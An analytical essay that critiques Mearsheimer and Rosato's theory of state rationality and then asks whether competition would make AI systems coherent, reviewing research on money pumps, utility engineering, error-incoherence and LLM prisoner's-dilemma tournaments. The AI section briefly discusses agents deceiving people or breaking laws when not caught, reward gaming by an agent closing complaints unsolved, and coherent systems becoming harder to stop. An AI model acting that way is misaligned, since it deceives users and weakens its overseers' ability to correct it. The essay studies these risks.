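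The theory behind the attack was largely realist. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had stored enough for two years at most. It could give up much of what it had won or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, which its leaders expected to mean war with the United States. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, argued that if war was coming, Japan should fight before its oil ran out. This fits the realist argument that a state losing power has reason to fight early.

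But the plan also required the Americans to accept a negotiated peace after losing the first battles, and Japan's leaders had little evidence that they would. They hoped that Germany would defeat Britain and that the American public would tire of the war. The theory about declining power was credible, but Japan could win only if its leaders were also right about American resolve. It is unclear whether Mearsheimer and Rosato's test applies to every step in the reasoning or only to the main theory.

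Survival is a difficult criterion here as well. In November 1941 the United States demanded that Japan withdraw its troops from China and Indochina, which would have left Japan independent. Suppose that accepting these terms gave Japan an 85 percent chance of staying independent for a generation, compared with 95 percent after winning a war and 35 percent after losing one. Fighting would then have been safer only if Japan had more than a five in six chance of winning, and its leaders were far less confident than that. They might have replied that 85 percent was far too high, because many of them thought that without an empire Japan would weaken and eventually lose its independence.

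The leaders did have a real debate. When Tōjō Hideki became prime minister in October, the emperor wanted him to reconsider the question of war from the beginning. On November 1, officials argued for about seventeen hours over whether to avoid war and endure the embargo, go to war at once, or prepare for war while continuing to negotiate. The foreign minister, Tōgō Shigenori, and the finance minister, Kaya Okinori, doubted that Japan could win a long war and were slow to give in. The meeting settled on preparing for war while negotiating.

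The debate was not uninhibited, though, given the withheld military figures and the burned report that Van Evera describes. Navy leaders who privately doubted that they could win avoided saying so plainly, partly because the navy had justified its budgets for years by preparing to fight the United States. Nationalist officers had also murdered several politicians in the 1930s, which gave everyone a reason to be careful. Withholding information is supposed to spoil deliberation, and it clearly happened here.

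Mearsheimer and Rosato point out that Yarhi-Milo did not challenge their reading of any of the ten cases, and they say the historical studies they used reflect the archives. Their reply doesn't help much with Pearl Harbor, because historians describe both the long meetings and the missing figures. Japan passes if "uninhibited" means only that ministers could object, but not if they also needed to have the facts.

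### Whether debate removes bias

Mearsheimer and Rosato expect debate to turn individual views into a rational policy. Yarhi-Milo objects that they never test this, and that discussion can strengthen a shared prejudice. People in a group sometimes suppress their doubts to conform, or end up with more extreme versions of what they already believed.

In 2022, Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues reported three large experiments on biases that can make people more hawkish, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss or disliking an offer because a rival made it. Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. Putting someone in charge of a group made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as badly as uniform ones. In another experiment, published in 2025, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of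 an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived.

Mearsheimer and Rosato answer that people who fill in a survey for a small reward are more careless than leaders making life-and-death choices. This is a reasonable worry, but Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two make decisions. High stakes might also make leaders think less clearly, since people often reason badly when frightened or exhausted.

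Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues collected records of 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own leanings. So debate influences policy, as Mearsheimer and Rosato's account requires, but a president who wants a particular answer may be able to get it by choosing whom to invite.

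In the *Critical Review* symposium, Kertzer (2024) argues in *How Political Psychologists Think* that the book misrepresents his field by mistaking revisions of particular modeling assumptions for rejections of rationality in general. Prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, illustrates the difference. In this theory, people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and will often risk losing everything to avoid a certain smaller loss. Japan's leaders may have made such a choice in 1941. A psychologist who describes people this way isn't calling them mad, because they still compare the options and pick the one they prefer.

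Kertzer also thinks the book makes bolder claims than its evidence can support. Mearsheimer and Rosato (2024) replied to their critics on conceptual and empirical grounds in *Homo Theoreticus*. In *Foreign Affairs*, they had already made a similar complaint about political psychologists, who they said offer only anecdotes and have no systematic evidence that mental shortcuts were at work even in their favorite cases, such as Germany in 1914. Yarhi-Milo denies this and cites work based on thousands of primary documents. But even if Mearsheimer and Rosato were right about 1914, a lack of evidence for mental shortcuts would not show that leaders were reasoning from a credible theory.

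### Real and staged deliberation

Yarhi-Milo's most damaging objection is that an observer often can't tell a real debate from a performance. Mearsheimer and Rosato treat Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as rational in their preface. Three days before the invasion, Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council about whether to recognize two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Every member supported him. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly.

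Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that Putin did not dismiss a single minister or top general in the run-up to the war. They also cite a 2008 message from William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, that Ukrainian membership in NATO was the brightest of red lines for the whole Russian elite. Gluck finds the message weak evidence, since a report of fears in 2008 can't show how the government made a decision fourteen years later. Many high-ranking officials apparently did not know what was coming even in the final weeks.

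Mearsheimer and Rosato's definition makes this problem worse, because policymakers who agree from the start can count as having deliberated. The minutes of a meeting may look the same whether officials agreed or were afraid to disagree.

Whether the invasion was rational also depends on what Putin wanted. In the GLG interview, Mearsheimer says that Putin invaded Ukraine to keep it out of NATO, and that trying to absorb it into a greater Russia would have been irrational. Russia claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions in September 2022. This doesn't prove that Putin had planned to annex them when he invaded, but it makes Mearsheimer's account of Putin's aims less certain than Mearsheimer suggests.

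### Stalin, Hitler and ideology

Roberts accepts that Soviet leaders deliberated before they invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, because Leonid Brezhnev consulted his colleagues. He adds that Mearsheimer and Rosato leave out an emotional cause, the breakdown of trust and comradely affection between Brezhnev and the Czechoslovak leader, Alexander Dubček. Stalin is a harder case because, although he read briefings and listened to outside views, at the height of his power he deliberated mostly in his own head. Roberts calls him a "one-man rational decision-maker" and asks whether his foreign policy was really less rational than Brezhnev's.

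If Mearsheimer and Rosato call a dictator's decision nonrational because he allowed no debate, they condemn a calculating ruler for how he organized his government. If they call it rational, any ruler who thinks hard enough counts as rational, and the requirement of debate has no effect in a dictatorship. The best reason to keep the requirement is the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stalin had dismissed warnings of the attack, and few of his subordinates dared to press him.

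Hitler's decision to launch that attack raises the question of how much ideology drove him. MacLean reports that Mearsheimer and Rosato quote Hitler and his generals sounding like straightforward realists, and treat racism as a secondary factor. Roberts doubts that anyone can separate Hitler's strategic reasoning from his racism. Even if Hitler had strategic reasons to fear the Soviet Union, his worldview made war seem the way to remove the threat. It also led to the mass murder of Soviet Jews and the ambition to enslave the Slavs.

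Ideology may also have distorted the strategic calculation, since judging the balance of power required an estimate of Soviet strength. German planners had expected to face about 200 Soviet divisions, but in August 1941 General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, noted in his diary that they had already counted 360. The mistake was partly understandable, because the Red Army had fought badly in Finland in the winter of 1939–40, and many British and American officers also expected Germany to win quickly. But Nazi contempt for Slavs and Jews made it easier to believe that the Soviet state would collapse. To the extent that this contempt influenced the estimate, a racial theory that Mearsheimer and Rosato consider noncredible contributed to a decision they call rational.

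### A theory for every policy

Almost any foreign policy is supported by at least one theory on Mearsheimer and Rosato's list. A government facing a rising rival can contain it, as an offensive realist would advise, or reassure it, as a defensive realist might. Liberal theories support trading with the rival or drawing it into international institutions. In the 1990s, expanding NATO and leaving it alone could both have met Mearsheimer and Rosato's standard of rationality.

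Yost is surprised to find liberalism on the list of credible theories, since Mearsheimer had attacked it in *The Great Delusion*. Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that they are not promoting realism, and that several theories can be credible because the world is so hard to understand. Their position is consistent, since a sensible person can hold a mistaken theory. But it means that "credible" rules out few theories, and a leader who wants to do something for a bad reason can usually find a credible theory to justify it.

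Leaders also seldom name their theories, so researchers have to infer them. Gluck's example is France, which sought an alliance with the Soviet Union before the Second World War. The policy fits realism, but that doesn't prove French leaders were thinking like realists. In four studies, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer found that quick, intuitive thinking favors retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends toward diplomacy. A tough policy that looks like applied realism may therefore be a gut reaction. Rathbun had proposed his own process standard in an earlier book. According to Law & Liberty's *What Does a Truly Rational Statesman Look Like?*, he faults scholars for assuming that everyone is rational without understanding what rationality requires.

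Mearsheimer and Rosato do allow a theory to lose its credibility. Yost notes that they accept the domino theory for the 1950s and 1960s but not for later decades. This makes outcomes relevant again, because although one failure doesn't make a decision irrational, enough failures can discredit the theory behind it. The next government that relies on that theory then fails their test of rationality. On Waltz's count, four rulers had already tried and failed to dominate Europe before Hitler did. Mearsheimer and Rosato don't explain the domino theory's loss of credibility in a way that shows why Hitler's strategy should have kept its own.

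### From ten decisions to most states

Mearsheimer and Rosato chose ten notorious decisions because they considered them hard cases. If even these were rational, ordinary decisions presumably are too. But this inference works only if a decision's reputation for irrationality is evidence that its makers reasoned badly. Mearsheimer says that most people judge rationality by outcomes, and that outcomes are no guide to it. If he is right, the ten decisions may be notorious only because they turned out badly, in which case they are no harder for his theory to explain than other decisions.

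Ten cases could still be strong evidence if Mearsheimer and Rosato had drawn them at random and judged each one correctly. If only half of all decisions were rational, ten random decisions would all be rational about once in a thousand tries. But suppose a judge calls every rational decision rational and, because the evidence is thin or the standard is lenient, also calls 80 percent of irrational ones rational. If half of all decisions are irrational, each decision then has a 90 percent chance of being called rational, and all ten are called rational about 35 percent of the time.

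The evidence is thin in some of the book's shorter cases. One is the American decision to advance into North Korea in 1950, which the psychologist Irving Janis attributed to groupthink. MacLean says that Mearsheimer and Rosato reject this explanation in a single paragraph, citing three books besides Janis's and not mentioning Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the troops. Gluck complains that, in their account of the escalation in Vietnam, they write that President Johnson met with his advisers but say almost nothing about what was discussed.

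The ten main cases also come from only five states, all of them great powers, whereas Fazal's list has about 200 states. Germany and the United States made three of the decisions each, Japan made two, and France and the Soviet Union made one each. Small states may reason better because they can survive fewer mistakes, or worse because they have fewer experts, and the book's main cases don't show which. Adding the four nonrational cases wouldn't give a reliable rate of rationality (ten of fourteen, or 71 percent), because Mearsheimer and Rosato picked those four to illustrate irrationality.

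Mearsheimer and Rosato partly concede the point. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *How States Think*, they caution that how often states are rational is "ultimately an empirical question" on which there is "limited evidence." A better test would draw decisions at random from a list of international crises and have several historians judge how each government reached its decision, using only records made before the outcome.

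### Why the claim doesn't support Waltz

Even if most states meet Mearsheimer and Rosato's standard, competition need not be the reason. Rosato says in the GLG interview that leaders can be expected to think carefully because international politics is dangerous. This argument relies on incentives, not on careless states disappearing or other states copying the careful ones.

Selection would also have little effect if most states are rational, because it works only when some states reason better than others. Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that Germany, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union all reasoned well in decisions that critics have held against them. If so, the quality of their reasoning can't explain why Germany and Japan ended 1945 under occupation and the other two ended it as superpowers.

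In Mearsheimer and Rosato's cases, the rational states tended to fare worse than the nonrational ones, which is roughly the opposite of what Waltz needs. Germany in 1914 and 1941 and Japan in 1941 were rational by this standard, and they lost those wars. The United States was nonrational in Cuba in 1961 and in Iraq in 2003, but it remained the strongest state in the world. Britain neglected its army and still finished the Second World War on the winning side. These cases don't show that deliberation harms states, since Mearsheimer and Rosato chose to look for rationality among notorious failures, and the United States was rich enough to absorb its mistakes. But if Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor was rational, evidence that most states are rational can't show that competition rewards prudence.

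Waltz's claim and the claim in *How States Think* can both be right, because they use different standards of rationality. Most governments might reason in good faith from plausible theories and still fight wars that a prudent calculator would have avoided. To test Waltz's claim, someone would have to ask whether a state that mainly wanted to survive would have made each of the same fourteen decisions, given what its leaders could have known. Such a state very probably would not have attacked Pearl Harbor.

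## Whether competition would make AI systems coherent

Competition could work faster on AI systems than on states, because developers can copy them exactly and often replace them within months. Some researchers expect competition to make advanced systems coherent, with consistent preferences and beliefs. This matters for safety because a system that steadily pursues a goal its developers didn't intend may be harder to stop than one that makes scattered mistakes.

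### The argument from exploitation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves and would come to express their goals as utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He reasoned that a system with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and get nothing in return. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better.

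A rival can profit from such preferences through what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an AI agent rents servers for a company. It prefers supplier A to B because A is cheaper, B to C because B is more reliable, and C to A because C is faster. It will pay $100 to move to a supplier it prefers. The agent starts with A, and a broker charges it $100 each time to switch to C, then to B, then back to A. Each trade fits the agent's preferences, but it ends up with its original contract and $300 less. With a budget of $30,000, it could repeat this cycle 100 times.

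In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) sets a stricter test, in which the victim knows beforehand what offers are coming. The server agent would pass. If it foresaw all three offers, it would switch to C and stop, because going on would bring it back to A, which it likes less than C. The broker would need a cleverer series of offers to exploit an agent that plans ahead.

Omohundro thinks that rivals in markets and in nature look for irrational behavior they can exploit, and so push their victims toward rationality. But he notes that rivals put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. He argues that a self-improving AI would go further by looking for every possible weakness in itself and removing each one unless the fix took too many resources.

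This last step relies on foresight, as does Waltz's appeal to incentives to behave sensibly. The server agent would have to recognize its circle of preferences as a flaw and then decide which preference to reverse. That decision would determine whether it ranked A, B or C highest. So even if the pressure to be coherent is strong, it doesn't determine which preferences the system will end up with.

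### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that a system can avoid exploitation without becoming an expected-utility maximizer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Thornley points out that the theorem does not involve exploitation. One of the four conditions is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

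Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer whichever pile gets an extra dollar. But she may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

A gap also looks exploitable. If she has the egg and a dollar, she might trade them for the album and then trade the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes a rule that she should never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If she can foresee the offers and her preferences are transitive, this rule never makes her act against them. The rule would also protect the server agent by making it refuse B after giving up A,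 but that refusal would go against its preference for B over C.

Within a single series of trades, her memory has the same effect as a complete ranking. Once she has chosen the album over the egg and the dollar, she behaves like someone who valued the album more all along. But on another day she might just as easily have kept the egg, so an observer who assumed she had a fixed ranking would predict her choices badly.

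A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. A hospital's scheduling assistant might come close if it ranked appointments by urgency but had no preference between a shorter wait and better privacy, and left that choice to the staff. The hospital might buy it for that reason. An example that works alone for months is harder to think of, because such a system would regularly face choices with nobody else there to make them.

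### Who does the selecting

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, which are variation, retention of traits and unequal success. He expects companies to adapt AI agents to many different tasks, companies with less capable designs to copy better ones, and new generations to arrive much faster than in biology.

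He mainly predicts selfishness, which is different from coherence. In one of his examples, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than an agent that must never break it, so it will generally do better. Whether it does depends on how often the authorities catch it and how much they fine its owner. Even if he is right, a system could deceive people whenever that helped with the current task without having any lasting goal.

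AI systems meet some of the conditions that states meet badly. A developer can duplicate a whole model without understanding how it works, whereas Chile needed years and foreign instructors to copy part of the Prussian army. Rivals can't copy a model that its developer keeps private, but they still catch up quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best private ones by an average of four months.

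Rank also changes quickly. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Then 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some changes in the lead were smaller than the index's margin of error, so the true number of changes may be lower.

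At this speed, even a modest advantage for coherent models could matter soon. Suppose half of all models in use are coherent, and the ratio of coherent to incoherent models rises by 10 percent each time the lead changes. Nine tenths of models would be coherent after 23 changes (ln 9 / ln 1.1), or about three years. But if coherence made models slightly less attractive to buyers, the share of coherent models would shrink just as fast.

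Developers select among their AI models before anyone else does. They decide which version to release and which training methods to use again, often based on test scores and cost. Some of the competition is between models from the same company. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from its o1-mini in December 2024, and its GPT-5 took it from its o3-pro in August 2025. Replacing a model in this way is more like breeding than conquest, because the developer can keep whatever it liked about the old one.

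AI products compete for customers, who want help with their own goals. The same assistant might write both a union's wage demands and the employer's reply. It should be consistent within each job, but a strong view of its own about wages would make it less useful to one of them. Many people also choose a product because it is cheap or comes with software they already have, and those choices don't depend on the model's preferences.

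Omohundro's argument applies best to autonomous agents that trade with one another and have to pay for their own computing. A broker who exploited such an agent would take the money it needed to keep running. This resembles the financial markets in which traders with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. But most companies could refill an exploited agent's budget if it earned enough in other ways.

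### What larger models say they prefer

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues including Hendrycks, tested whether language models have coherent preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and made them choose "A" or "B." They also reversed the order of the options, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first.

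They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and looked for the values that best predicted the choices:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. If x's average utility is one unit higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time.

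More capable models fit this formula better. They also had circular preferences less often, in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triads for the largest models. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in 25 percent of triads, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices among three options are circular. This is good evidence that large models rank short descriptions consistently, so a broker would have trouble finding a circular preference to exploit.

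It is weaker evidence of completeness, because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't show a gap in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness across different versions of a question as a sign of completeness. Researchers could test this better by following Thornley and improving one option slightly. If a model picked the egg over the album half the time, and adding a dollar to the egg didn't change that, it might have a gap. The researchers would also need to check that it preferred the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

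Models' stated preferences also predicted their answers to open-ended questions only some of the time. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option that ranked highest in their stated preferences in just over 60 percent of cases. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings.

Another result is evidence against coherence. The researchers offered models $1,000 immediately or a different amount after a delay of up to five years. The larger the model, the better a hyperbolic curve described its choices. On such a curve, a payment of X dollars in t months is worth X / (1 + kt) now, where k measures impatience. If k is 0.1, an agent would take $1,000 today over $1,150 in two months, because the later payment is worth only $958 to it now. But if both payments were a year further away, they would be worth about $455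 and $479, so the agent would prefer to wait for the larger one, then switch to the $1,000 once the year had passed.

A broker could charge the agent a small fee to exchange the earlier payment for the later one, and another fee a year later to exchange it back. The experiment only compared immediate payments with delayed ones, so it did not test for these reversals directly. But an agent that reapplied the same curve each month would reverse its choices in this way. Mazeika and colleagues emphasize instead that the curve gives considerable weight to the distant future.

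Competition's contribution to the coherence the researchers found is also unclear. The rankings of larger models were both more consistent and more alike, and the researchers suspect they were more alike because developers train the models on much of the same text. If the shared text also explains the consistency, models became coherent without any rival exploiting their mistakes. Competition could still spread coherence as a side effect if customers chose larger models because they were better at other things.

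### Errors on longer tasks

A model may rank outcomes consistently in short answers and still behave erratically during a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose answers vary but average out to the correct one scores 1.

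Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, among other tasks. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions tend to require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were noticeably less consistent.

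Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models had less error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, it stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew, so the larger models seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

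Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure, error-incoherence, can rise while a model becomes more reliable. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10 has an error-incoherence of 25 percent. A larger model with 6 of each has an error-incoherence of 50 percent, even though its answers vary less. A company considering the larger model would probably care more that total error fell from 40 to 12.

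The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training objectives matched them fairly well. They worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model on the wrong objective. A customer-service agent rewarded for closing complaints might learn to close them very consistently without solving anything. Competition could encourage this if the developer advertised how quickly the agent closed complaints.

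Developers can make an AI system somewhat more consistent by combining several of its attempts. In a test with o4-mini, averaging a number of answers divided the variance by that number and left the bias unchanged. Averaging eight answers would therefore cut the variance to an eighth, but it would require about eight times as much computing. Customers will pay for that where mistakes are expensive, as in tax advice, but probably not for a birthday poem. Averaging also doesn't work well for actions that can't be undone, such as an agent sending an email or a government fighting a war, because they can't be repeated and averaged.

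The researchers also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and other people ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. This might reflect how we judge complicated things. A large company does more than an ant, so we have more chances to notice its contradictions. The survey is still a reason not to assume that intelligence and coherence always increase together.

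### Language models in a tournament

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) made language models compete directly in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Each of the main tournaments began with two copies of each of 12 strategies. Ten strategies were simple programs, including one that chooses at random and tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The other two were language models from Google and OpenAI. After every player had played every other, the researchers gave successful strategies more copies and unsuccessful ones fewer for the next phase. Each tournament had five phases.

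They also varied the chance that a match would end after each round, which changes what a good player should do. Against tit for tat, if that chance is 10 percent, a player who always cooperates can expect about 29 points and a player who always defects about 14. If the chance is 75 percent, the cooperator can expect 4 points and the defector about 5.3.

The table gives the number of copies in the final phase for the newer pair of models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

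| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini | OpenAI | Random | Most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 0 | Bayesian program (7) |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | None; every strategy kept 2 |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | 0 | Gemini (16) |

Gemini cooperated on 85 percent of its moves when matches were long and on only 2 percent when they were very short. OpenAI's model cooperated on 88 percent in the long matches and 96 percent in the very short ones, and it was eliminated by the third phase of the tournament with the shortest matches. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret Gemini's change as strategic reasoning, partly because the models' written explanations discussed how long the match might last and what the opponent was likely to do. Gemini could also have learned from its training data the standard advice to defect in a single round, though it still had to recognize that the advice applied.

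The tournaments rewarded points rather than coherence. OpenAI's model behaved much the same way across tournaments, and its moves would fit a stable preference for cooperating over winning. If it had such a preference, it was coherent and died out anyway, just as Melos may have been coherent and was still destroyed. Gemini behaved very differently from one tournament to another, but its moves could fit the single goal of scoring as many points as possible.

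Random play also survived when the chance of ending was 25 percent, although the researchers had squared each strategy's relative score to strengthen selection. It survived partly because they rounded the results to whole players. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12 percent above the average to gain a third, and about 13 percent below it to lose one. Smaller differences had no effect, much as a slightly better foreign policy may not change a state's rank.

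These results are also uncertain because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main tournaments only once, with small models that developers have since replaced. In another contest, OpenAI's model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku both cooperated in about 96 percent of moves. Each started with four copies, but Claude finished with five and OpenAI's model with three. Claude may have been better at choosing when to forgive, or just lucky.

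A tournament's rules remove a losing player, but a company whose server agent kept losing money to a broker would have cheaper options than replacing it with a coherent one. For instance, the company could limit the agent to one change of supplier a month. The agent's preferences would still be circular, but they would cost the company at most $1,200 a year in fees.
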